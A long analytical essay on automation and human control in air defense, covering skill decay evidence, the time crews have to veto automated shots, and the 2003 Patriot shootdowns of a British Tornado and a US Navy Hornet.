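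Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI software in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centers introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centers used the software on some days and not on others. The same 19 experienced doctors did all the examinations compared, 795 before and 648 after. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and adjusting for patients' age and sex changed the result little.

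A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, and much else changed. In January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Counting examinations with and without AI, their caseload rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the inspection. Rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary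 ones. The study also had no comparison group of centers without AI over the same months.

Another of their figures makes a change in patients or workload look more likely. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, even though such software raises detection by about eight percentage points on average in trials. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or adenomas had become harder for everyone to find.

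Even if the software did cause the drop, "skill decay" may be the wrong term. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience and still did almost half of their examinations unaided, so they were hardly out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when the software was helping. A habit of looking less could form within weeks and might also disappear quickly.

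A Japanese study that was larger and longer than the Polish one found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one center for three years after it installed the software in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with the software to 2,356 matched ones without it. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived got better even when working without it, and the others stayed about the same. However, this study was also observational, and it covered a single hospital.

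The choice of measure may matter too. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, notes that doctors working without the software found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate found with it. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, a good overall detection rate can hide worse performance on the cases that matter most. An air defense crew's score on a hundred ordinary tracks could similarly hide how it would handle the friendly jet.

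Doctors may still do better overall with the software. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in which the software significantly raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Unaided skill matters when the software is off or wrong. The medical studies give reason to check whether experienced people lose that skill, but they are far from establishing that this happens. They provide little evidence about beginners, since the Polish doctors were all veterans and the Japanese study left out examinations by novices.

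### The generation problem

Bainbridge worried that operators who had once run a plant by hand would be replaced by people who had only ever monitored one. These newer operators catch fewer of the machine's mistakes, even if it is as reliable as before.

This makes the drawbacks of automation easy to miss. The first crews take part in trials of a new system, and they may correct its errors so smoothly that it seems more reliable than it is. By the time they retire, nobody is still comparing automated and manual operation.

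In 1979 the psychologist Harry Bahrick found that people with earlier training in a subject remembered more of it later, even though everyone had been equally proficient when the latest training ended. This result, which Arthur and colleagues cite, suggests that ordinary tests would not distinguish a former manual operator from a newcomer. By analogy, both could pass the same Patriot course with the same marks, but the newcomer would be worse a year later.

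The most reassuring evidence on retention comes from the first generation, people who learned the skill before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues studied pilots who had first learned to fly by hand, and they warn that their findings may not hold if airlines put less emphasis on those skills in early training. Good retention among such pilots doesn't show that someone who starts with the automation will ever have the skill.

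The first generation of Patriot operators has left the Army. A soldier who worked on the less automated Hawk before Patriot arrived in 1984 would have completed a 30-year career by 2014. Some of what these soldiers knew must survive in manuals and in the people they trained, but Aaron Welch, a retiring Army operations leader, doubts that judgment is passed on this way. Interviewed about veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan for Army Times' *Can the US military preserve decades of wartime experience* (2026), he said that procedures can be written down and skills practiced, but judgment comes from years of making decisions under pressure and living with the consequences.

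The generation problem is still a prediction that nobody has tested on weapons crews. Later operators might make up for their lack of manual experience by knowing the automation better than their predecessors. Comparing crews from different generations would not show whether they do, because the crews also differ in age, training and aptitude, and aptitude alone can matter as much as a year of experience. An army could test the prediction by randomly choosing some new operators to sort and identify simulated tracks by hand before they see the computer do it. A year later, it would compare how they and their classmates handle the same simulated jet after the computer misclassifies it.

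## Whether the engagement clock leaves time for human takeover

Even an operator who has kept every skill needs time to use them. In air defense, the time available depends mostly on distances and speeds, so anyone who knows these can estimate in advance the most time a crew could have.

### Calculating the decision window

The decision window closes when an interceptor launched any later would miss the chosen intercept point. For a target flying straight at the defended site, its length is:

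window = (R − r) / v − r / u − t

R is the distance at which the radar first sees the target, r is the distance to the intercept point, v is the target's speed, u is the interceptor's average speed, and t is the time the system takes to form a track. The first term is the target's travel time to the intercept point, and the second is the interceptor's flight time.

Suppose a ship's radar is 15 meters above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 meters. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 25 km away. (The radar horizon in kilometers is roughly 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the two heights in meters, which gives 25.2.) The captain wants to hit the missile 5 km from the ship. The interceptor averages 800 meters per second, so it needs about 6 seconds to travel that distance. The system also needs 8 seconds to form a track.

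A missile flying at 280 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, takes 72 seconds to reach the intercept point. Tracking and interceptor flight take 14 of those seconds, which leaves the crew about 58. A missile flying at 800 meters per second takes 25 seconds, which leaves about 11. The second missile is less than three times as fast, but it leaves the crew less than a fifth as much time because tracking and interceptor flight still take 14 seconds.

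Engineers can lengthen the window far more than operators can. Against the faster missile, doubling the radar's height adds about 8 seconds. A radar aircraft at 3,000 meters could detect the same missile from about 235 km, and if the ship could use that track, its window would grow from 11 seconds to about four and a half minutes.

The formula gives the time available to an operator who has to approve the shot. In automatic mode, the computer may fire as soon as a track meets its criteria, so the operator can have almost no time to veto the launch, even when the target is far away.

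The formula also applies only if the computer has identified the target correctly. The friendly jet in the imagined battery is no threat, so the lieutenant could safely study its track for five minutes. The lieutenant has a deadline only because the computer has labeled the jet a cruise missile, so the computer's mistake also limits the time available to catch it.

Something similar seems to have happened in Iran on January 8, 2020, when the crew of a Tor-M1, a short-range missile system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed all 176 people on board. Bode and Watts recount the Iranian commander's explanation that the operator, whose unit had repeatedly heard that cruise missiles were coming, mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the data. The ten-second limit followed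 from the mistake, because an airliner on its normal route did not require such a fast decision. This account comes from the force that fired, which had an interest in stressing the pressure on its operator.

### Warning times by threat

Public sources seldom give how long a crew has to decide. Most give the time from detection to impact, or from detection to a siren, and only part of that time is available to the crew.

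Mortar bombs probably leave an operator the least time to take over. The US Army protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan with a land version of the Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down rockets, shells and mortar bombs. According to the US Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, a human operator certifies the target, and an alarm then gives soldiers "the seconds they need to take cover". The Army doesn't say how long the operator has, but the certification and the warning must both fit within the bomb's short flight.

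For short-range rockets, the best public figures come from Israel's civil warning system. Israel National News reports that the system detects launches from Lebanon 15 to 90 seconds before the siren sounds, depending on the location. Extra warning time is expensive. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020) reported that the defense establishment spent about 400 million shekels on the system in 2015–2019, and that warnings around the Gaza Strip had become "a few seconds" longer.

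Ballistic missiles from Iran have much farther to fly. The Times of Israel's *IDF Home Front Command set to alter warning times for Iranian attacks* put the early warning after a detected launch at about 10 minutes, with sirens 90 seconds before impact. The Jerusalem Post reported that warnings usually came at least five minutes before the sirens. But Fabian (2026), in *IDF operational factors rather than technical issues responsible for shorter than usual*, reported that warning times shrank to between one and three minutes during attacks in March 2026, which the military attributed to conditions affecting detection, not to a technical fault. A crew therefore can't rely on the usual warning time for a type of missile, even within one war.

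The commander of the destroyer USS Mason told CBS that his ship could detect Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles one to two minutes out, but that he had only 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide what to do (the full interview is in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*).

Calculations that leave out the interceptor's flight time can overstate how long operators have to act. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) divided distance by speed to estimate that a ship would have 1.5 minutes to respond if its radar detected a Chinese DF-17 hypersonic missile at 310 km. With the speed they list for the Navy's Standard Missile 2 and 8 seconds for tracking, an intercept 50 km from the ship would leave only about 26 seconds before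 the interceptor had to launch. An intercept at 100 km would be impossible because the interceptor would arrive too late.

Sea-skimming missiles can get very close to a ship before anyone stops them. The CBS report also described a Houthi cruise missile that was a mile from another US destroyer when the ship's Phalanx shot it down. At 280 meters per second, a missile covers that distance in less than six seconds. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from a US Navy weapons center, describes such guns as built for automated responses that "exceed human reaction times".

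The time crews have to decide varies most for aircraft, because an aircraft may not be heading for the defended site. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, while the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes had several minutes before shooting down an airliner in 1988. The Tor-M1 can reportedly go from identification to launch in eight seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long its crew has to decide.

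Slow drones leave operators the most time to take over. At the speed Jones and colleagues give for Iran's Shahed-129, just under 3 km a minute, an Army Sentinel radar with a range of 75 km would detect one about 26 minutes before it arrived.

### Several targets at once

A salvo divides the window among several targets. The table uses the ship from the illustration and assumes that four identical targets arrive together and one person considers them in turn. The slowest speed is the one Jones and colleagues list for the Shahed-129, and the fastest is the one they list for the Moskit, a Russian anti-ship missile.

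| Target | Speed (m/s) | Decision window | Time per target in a salvo of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 49 | about 400 s | 100 s |
| Subsonic missile | 280 | 58 s | 14 s |
| Supersonic missile | 800 | 11 s | 3 s |
| Moskit | 1,029 | 5 s | 1 s |

Equal shares are only a rough guide. A crew may be able to judge a group of tracks together if they all came from the same launch site, which saves a lot of time. But the crew could then judge a friendly jet flying near the group as part of it, without considering the jet separately.

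Real attacks also mix fast and slow targets. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported that two destroyers escorting merchant ships in the Gulf of Aden had defeated three anti-ship ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile over two days. In a mixed attack, the last target to appear may have the earliest deadline, so the crew has to keep reprioritizing the tracks as well as judging them. Attacks can also last for hours. Task & Purpose, in an article on the destroyer USS Carney, mentions twelve drones and two cruise missiles fired over ten hours. That averages one every 43 minutes, although several may have come at once.

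In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, Grigoraș and Mușat call for more automation against drones, mainly because drones can attack in large numbers. They argue that a swarm has time to get through if operators must analyze each track and activate each weapon by hand. The table partly supports this argument. An operator has plenty of time to deal with one slow drone, but would have only ten seconds for each of forty arriving at once.

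### How long people need

Researchers have measured takeover most often in cars. A car that partly drives itself sounds an alert when it reaches a situation it can't handle, and the driver has to take over within a set time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the alert and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

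That mean is a poor basis for planning because some drivers take far longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator tests, takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and drivers doing another task took much longer, according to The Irish Times' *Slow 'takeover time' a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*.

A quick takeover may also be poorly informed. Drivers take about the same time to get their hands back on the wheel in different situations, apparently because the movement is largely a reflex, but the time they need to regain conscious control varies. They also respond faster when they have less time. In results from Shahini and colleagues included in the review, drivers given 5, 8 or 10 seconds took an average of 2.05, 2.45 and 2.60 seconds, respectively. Takeovers also tend to be worse under shorter limits. A weapon crew that always responds within its window may likewise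 be managing this by checking less.

Understanding the situation takes longer than the first action. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given 7 seconds, a common allowance in experiments, still had low situation awareness. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain it. Liang and colleagues also subtracted average takeover times from the time limits that various studies recommended, and found that drivers needed about 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 they took to respond.

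Recovery from an interruption takes a similar amount of time. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, sampled more than 13,000 interruptions of a complex task and found that people's responses kept getting faster for about 15 seconds after they resumed it. An operator who turns from a radio call to a doubtful track would probably respond slowly for much of an 11-second window.

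These figures probably understate how long an air defense operator needs. A driver hears an alert and can look at the road. The lieutenant gets no warning that a jet has been misclassified and sees only its symbol on the screen. On the other hand, a missile crew is trained and already watching the tracks, so it may start from a better position than drivers who were playing a game on a tablet. No public experiment appears to have timed how long a missile crew takes to catch a misclassified aircraft.

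### Three kinds of takeover

Whether the window is long enough depends on what the operator has to do in it. A reflex veto means pressing "hold fire" as soon as a signal comes. The driving results suggest this takes one to three seconds, which fits even into the 11-second window. But the reason for the veto has to come from someone or something else, such as a controller shouting that the aircraft is friendly, because an operator who vetoes without a reason is as likely to stop a correct shot as a mistaken one.

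To make an informed veto, the operator must notice that a track is doubtful, recall or rebuild the picture around it, check it against evidence the computer lacks and then stop the shot. Students tested by Thackray and colleagues took 7.6 seconds on average to respond to an obvious error among 16 aircraft. Adding 7 to 15 seconds for situation awareness, an assumed 15 for one question to headquarters and its answer, and 2 for the keys gives roughly 30 to 40 seconds. That would fit into the subsonic missile's 58 seconds but not the supersonic missile's 11, and it would take up all of the 30 seconds that White's Patriot officer mentioned. Handling two doubtful tracks in a row would take more than 58 seconds. The estimate combines results from students and drivers with a guess about the radio, so it is precise enough to distinguish 11 seconds from 58 but not 30 from 40.

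Full manual control takes minutes at least. The crew would have to classify and identify every track, rank the threats and assign launchers while new tracks appeared. Like Bainbridge's plant operators before a shift, the crew would first need time to get a feel for the situation. It could switch to manual control between attacks or against a few slow drones, but would hardly have time to do so after noticing an error in the middle of a missile attack.

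Some interceptors can be aborted in flight, which gives the crew a further chance to intervene after launch. If the ship in the illustration fires at the last moment, its interceptor flies for about 6 seconds, which leaves time for little more than a reflex abort. If the computer fires as soon as it has a track, an interceptor with enough range will fly longer and meet the target farther out. The flight would last about 21 seconds against the 280-meter-per-second missile, ending 17 km from the ship, and about 12 seconds against the 800-meter-per-second missile, ending 9 km out.

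Early firing therefore doesn't have to rule out human intervention. A crew could let the computer launch, keep checking the target, and abort if it turned out to be friendly. A justified abort would waste an interceptor, and the Navy's Standard missiles can cost as much as $4 million each. If the crew aborted by mistake, a replacement launched at once would still hit the slower missile about 13 km out, but it would be too late for the planned intercept of the faster one at 5 km.

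This plan depends on an abort command that works until the last seconds and on a crew that keeps questioning whether the target is hostile after firing at it. Not every system has such a command. Bode and Watts quote an analyst who describes the Russian-made Buk, the type of system that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, as "all automatic after the launch starts". If the abort fails, the friendly pilot loses the protection that waiting to fire would have given.

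### Bainbridge's rule for fast failures

Bainbridge matched the operator's role to how quickly a failure develops. If there are several minutes to respond, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut the process down by hand. If there is less time, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practiced until they need no thought. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the possible failures to ensure that the practice covers every category. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and failure would be unacceptable, she concluded that the process "should not be built".

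The rule supports automatic firing against a missile that leaves 11 seconds to respond. But it also applies to the other way a battery can fail, which is by shooting down a friendly jet. If no one has time for an informed veto, the battery also needs a reliable automatic way to avoid firing at friendly aircraft. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is one such method, but it does not work if the jet's transponder is broken. A practiced hold-fire drill would help a crew that had received a warning, but it cannot meet Bainbridge's condition that every category be covered, because an enemy can invent new categories.

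Jones and colleagues' project shows how easily the second failure can get less attention. They divided an engagement into 17 steps and spread the time equally among them, which gives each step about five seconds in the 1.5-minute case. Their simulation started by assuming full automation for that case and human decisions for a 58.7-minute drone case, so it does not show where people become too slow. For cases in between, they chose the amount of automation by rating the risk of each step. They gave a wrong classification the lowest likelihood on a five-point scale and the second-highest consequence, and recommended that the computer classify the target and then inform the operator. That likelihood rating looks optimistic given Patriot's history. According to Bode and Watts, the Army knew before the 2003 shootdowns that Patriot's track classification was not completely reliable.

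The last part of Bainbridge's rule is harder to apply to weapons than to industrial plants, because the missiles will still come if nobody builds the air-defense battery. Commanders cannot use the rule to choose when a failure of the automated battery and a failure to stop the missiles are both unacceptable.

It is more useful as a rule for deciding when to turn on automatic mode. A short-range gun on a ship with no friendly aircraft nearby comes close to satisfying it, but a long-range battery under a route used by returning jets does not. If the battery is likely to face slow drones or aircraft, the crew also has little reason to take the risk, since they would usually have time to approve each shot.

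### Control over the single shot

Bode and Watts argue more generally that human control over particular targeting decisions in air defense has become increasingly "meaningless" because of the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on their operators. They also mean that control has gradually lost meaning, as each upgrade moved another task to the machine without anyone deciding how small the human role should become.

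Bode and Watts use a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the top level, people deliberate about each target before attacking. At the bottom, the program selects and attacks targets without them. In the two levels just above the bottom, the program either needs a person's approval before it attacks or gives a person limited time to veto the attack. Bode and Watts argue that these two levels can become the same in practice. An operator who has only a few seconds to decide can't examine the target any more carefully under one arrangement than the other.

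That is right about the operator's understanding, but the two levels still differ when the operator does nothing. Requiring approval protects the friendly jet even when there is no time to think, but it also lets a real missile through whenever the operator hesitates.

According to Bode and Watts, meaningful control requires operators to understand how the system chooses targets, where it is weak, and the situation they are in. They also need to be able to scrutinize the system's decisions, for instance by using sources other than its own output, and to abort an attack. Only some of these requirements depend on how much time operators have. Even an excellent crew cannot make an informed veto in 11 seconds, but a crew that doesn't know how its computer misclassifies aircraft could fail even if it had ten minutes to decide.

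The evidence for their broader claim is weaker. They analyze five shootdowns that went wrong, so they cannot say how often operators made good use of a few seconds or quietly stopped a bad shot. The time needed for judgment also varies too much between threats for one conclusion to cover all air defense. Based on the figures above, control over a single shot is close to meaningless against supersonic sea-skimmers and mortar bombs, uncertain against ballistic missiles, and quite possible against a lone drone or aircraft.

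### Judgment before the engagement

Defenders of automatic modes can accept most of this and reply that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they choose the mode, the zone in which the weapon may fire, the target criteria and the time to switch it off. Even critics of autonomous weapons have found this argument persuasive. Bode and Watts note that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has treated air defense systems as largely unproblematic, because they attack munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and a person can override them.

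Grigoraș and Mușat make a more limited version of the argument. They want people to keep the final say over whether a track is hostile, with AI helping them find and identify it. Once a person has confirmed the target, the system could choose a weapon and carry out the engagement by itself. They point out that choosing and firing weapons by hand distracts operators from identification, where mistakes matter most. This is a good reason to automate the later steps, but operators still have to identify the target in the same limited time. Against a fast missile or a large swarm, they would have little more time to think than the lieutenant has.

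Only decisions made before the target appears are completely free of the engagement's time pressure. A commander who sets a firing zone in advance can consult the flight schedule, ask a colleague and try the settings on a simulator. The half-hour limit on attention does not apply, and the commander does not have to reconstruct the situation in seconds. In these respects, deciding early avoids the problems Bainbridge described.

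Having a commander write the target criteria does not avoid all the ironies of automation. The commander takes on part of the designer's job and can make the designer's mistakes. In 2003, Patriot crews worked with criteria based on radar-homing missiles from around the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The commander gets as little feedback as an operator at the console, because a bad setting does no visible harm until the wrong aircraft meets the criteria. Choosing good criteria also requires knowing how the computer makes mistakes, which an officer who has only supervised it may never have learned.

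Someone still has to monitor for changes that make the settings unsuitable, such as a failed data link or a moved air route. This is easier than spotting one bad track, since many such changes are scheduled or can trigger an alarm, and there may be minutes or hours to respond. But people can stop questioning a setting that has worked for months as easily as they stop questioning a reliable computer.

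The most important limit of earlier judgment is that it covers kinds of targets rather than individual aircraft such as the jet. Suppose the imagined battery's commander forbids automatic fire in a corridor that friendly jets use on their way home. This protects the jet with the broken transponder as long as it stays in the corridor. If damage or bad weather pushes it outside, the computer again classifies it as a cruise missile and fires. Widening the corridor would protect more jets, but it would also give an enemy who had watched the jets' routes a better path for missiles. The commander can choose between these risks in advance but cannot know which track won't fit the rule.

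A different standing order could catch some of the exceptions by switching the battery to semi-automatic mode whenever a friendly aircraft is overdue, and keeping it there until someone has accounted for the aircraft. The commander might have to refuse during a missile attack, but on a quiet night the switch would do little harm. The crew would need to count the jets out and back, and would have an hour, not 11 seconds, to find out that the fourth is missing.

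## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The imagined jet with the broken transponder closely resembles a British Tornado bomber that a US Patriot missile hit during the US-led invasion of Iraq. The Tornado was the second of a pair flying home to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile struck at 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, and instantly killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. Ten days later, a Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

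The public evidence is much better for the Tornado than for the Hornet. The British Ministry of Defence's six-page *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The US Army's reports on the two shootdowns are classified. Most of what the public knows about the Hornet comes from a press summary by US Central Command, from journalists' unnamed sources and from Hawley, who read documents from the Army's inquiries in 2004.

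### The Tornado

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, appeared and seemed to be heading straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met all the classification criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

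The track was the Tornado, which was just under 18,000 feet and beginning its descent to the base. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the descending bomber met them. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits for a track to be reclassified may not survive if it is a real anti-radiation missile.

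Accounts of the crew's experience differ. The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology". The British board called the crew fully trained, but found that their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them for Iraq's particular missiles or for false alarms. Both could be accurate, since soldiers can finish training without having encountered a doubtful track. The board's published findings omit the crew's ranks and years of service.

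The crew also had very little information from outside the battery. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and had no data link to the wider air picture. They could not have counted the Tornados as they left and returned. The board thought a crew with more information would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

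The crew could not tell from the cockpit that the Tornado's IFF had failed. Ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a kind of power failure that might not trigger a cockpit warning. Pilots had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed. Bainbridge's demand that automatic systems "fail obviously" therefore applied to the aircraft as much as to the battery.

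Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a second, unencrypted kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, but it would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power.

The board wrote that the crew launched the missile, but the published findings do not show whether the battery was in semi-automatic mode, in which an officer would have approved the shot, or in automatic mode, in which the crew would have let the system fire. In either mode, the crew would have had the same minute to act and the same symbol to judge by, so requiring their approval might not have saved the Tornado. The US investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

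### The Hornet

Soldiers in the battalion that shot down the Hornet had been seeing false missiles for weeks. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, describes an incident that Riggs and his crew saw while living with the battalion in Kuwait before the invasion. Soldiers in the operations center were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

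More often, the radar showed missiles where there was nothing. A Patriot battery in Jordan had the same problem before the war, but an internal Army report found that no one had told the units in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer there could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice telling them from real ones.

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby to give commanders a second look before any shot. On the night of April 2, White and another Hornet pilot passed near Karbala, in central Iraq, while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission. Central Command put the time at about 11:30 p.m., according to AFP's *Patriot missile may have downed missing warplane* (2003). Central Command's investigators said in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that one Patriot battery first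 reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

Riggs's sources said the symbol looked more credible than any earlier false track. It came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery's own position.

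The tactical director, the officer running the battle from the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley reports that the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting had kept it from firing. Once the launchers were ready, the computer fired. The director either did not know which mode the battery was in or forgot, under pressure, what the order would do.

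Central Command's investigators described the order similarly. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, they said that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", that the battery then fired two interceptors, and that soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining that status. They did not say which procedures.

An operator could have called up the track's speed, which would show whether it was moving like a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources said the Patriots launched before anyone checked it. White radioed that he saw two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but they reached him in less than ten seconds, Navy officials told his father. The battery's screen showed the supposed ballistic missile as destroyed, so the crew's first feedback was that they had succeeded, and they celebrated.

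#### What the radar saw

The accounts differ on what was on the screen. Central Command's investigators said that operators mistook the Hornet for a missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, also described the Hornet as misclassified. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track and that there was no missile. The PAC-3 interceptor turned on its own radar near the predicted position, searched for a missile and found the Hornet, which was there by chance.

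If the symbol was the Hornet, the crew could probably have caught the error by checking its speed. If the symbol was a phantom, its speed might have looked right for a missile, and the Hornet would have been a separate track. Riggs's sources said that the command post's screen showed a second target nearby, which the system labeled unknown. That detail favors Hawley's later version, but it comes from unnamed soldiers. A recording could have shown which version was right, but none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

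The agreement between the two batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because two radars of the same design, running the same software in the same interference, can make the same mistake. The operators nonetheless treated the second report as independent confirmation.

#### The battery that waited

The same sources told Riggs about a third battery, roughly 100 miles to the south. White's wingman was still in the air, and on this battery's screen the wingman's Hornet suddenly changed from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers waited, looked more closely at the flight data and did not fire.

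The next day, 15 ballistic missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had killed White. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers held fire because they no longer trusted the system.

These are the only reported cases from the war in which Patriot crews clearly overruled the computer, and no official inquiry has published an account of them. If the reports are accurate, crews from the same battalion, with much the same training, could catch the computer's mistakes. The southern battery could do so because it was farther from the front and had more time, and the other because it had learned from the computer's errors the night before.

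### How the Army came to trust automatic mode

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army already preferred automatic mode as the normal way to use the system. The early studies gave reasons not to use the mode against aircraft, because its rules were "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Patriot included the mode anyway because the Safeguard logic was available and a largely automated defense might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union, when commanders would accept far greater risks. This assessment led to the initial guidance not to use the mode.

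The Army reversed the guidance after the 1991 Gulf War. Soldiers reported that Patriot had nearly shot down friendly aircraft several times in automatic mode, but it never did, and Hawley recalls that the Army came home "very full of itself" about the system. The Army then cut crew experience and training. Hawley gives no figures for either cut, so it is unclear how much less prepared crews were in 2003 than in 1991.

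The Army had other warnings. Patriot's computer had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests. According to Hawley, software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. Developers looked for better technology, while units still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon head of operational testing, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had already revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe in the early 1990s.

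By 2003, crews therefore trusted the computer partly because they had been taught to. In laboratory studies of complacency, by contrast, people come to rely on automation because they have watched it work. At least in the battalion Riggs accompanied, crews had also seen the computer fail. After Patriot's first real intercept of the war, one soldier told him that he had initially wondered whether the missile was real.

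### Sorting the causes

In 2004, Major General Vane, who commanded the air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He believed that operators had been inattentive, had not understood what their displays showed and had trusted the automation absolutely. Hawley's team spent the summer and fall interviewing people, reading documents from the inquiries and observing crews.

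They concluded that the trouble started with the designers, who automated what they could without working out which tasks this would leave to people, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. This is the first step in Bainbridge's argument, and it fits the evidence well. Other causes fit her argument less well or not at all.

| Cause | Tornado | Hornet |
|---|---|---|
| Residual tasks | Spotting a friendly jet that met the criteria for a missile | Telling a false track from a real one; remembering what "ready" would do in automatic mode |
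| Missing skill | No training on false alarms | No way to practice on false tracks |
| Monitoring | Patriot crew saw the track but did not question it | Crews saw the track; no one checked its speed before launch |
| Causes outside Bainbridge's argument | Failed IFF, missing codes and communications, a route planned without regard to Patriot's position | Radar interference, poor coordination, unshared warnings |

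Both crews responded promptly to a prominent symbol and failed to check whether it was right. This monitoring failure was closer to automation bias than to a vigilance decrement. The published findings do not suggest that either crew noticed its track late, and each acted within the available time. The Tornado approached at an hour when most people are sleepy, but the British board did not list fatigue as a contributory factor.

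Even that label depends partly on hindsight. Iraq was firing real missiles at coalition forces, and the crews of both batteries believed they were the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no evidence against the computer's answer, though they might have found reason to doubt it by watching the track longer. It is hard to say how much checking the crews should have done when they expected to die within a minute.

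The evidence that Patriot operators never acquired some skills is better than the evidence that their skills had faded. Nobody had measured their skills before the war, so skill decay remains a guess. But the British board and the US Army's board separately criticized the training. According to Hawley, the Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". He adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and in the battalion command post.

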